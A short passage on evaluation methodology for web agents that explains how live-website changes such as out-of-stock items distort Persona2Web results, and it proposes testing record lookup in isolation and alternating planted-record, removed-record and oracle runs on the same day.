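Live websites make even that comparison difficult, as the repeated Persona2Web runs showed. If an item goes out of stock, a run that would have succeeded counts as a failure, because the agent can get at most half marks for completing the task and success requires full marks.

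A tester can avoid much of this by testing the lookup separately. A false absence report usually depends on the store, the query and the model, and the tester can freeze these and rerun the lookup without opening a website. For tests of the whole task, the tester can alternate on the same day between runs with the planted record, runs with the record removed and runs in the oracle condition. A change to the website will then affect all three conditions about equally, so the differences between them will still be informative.
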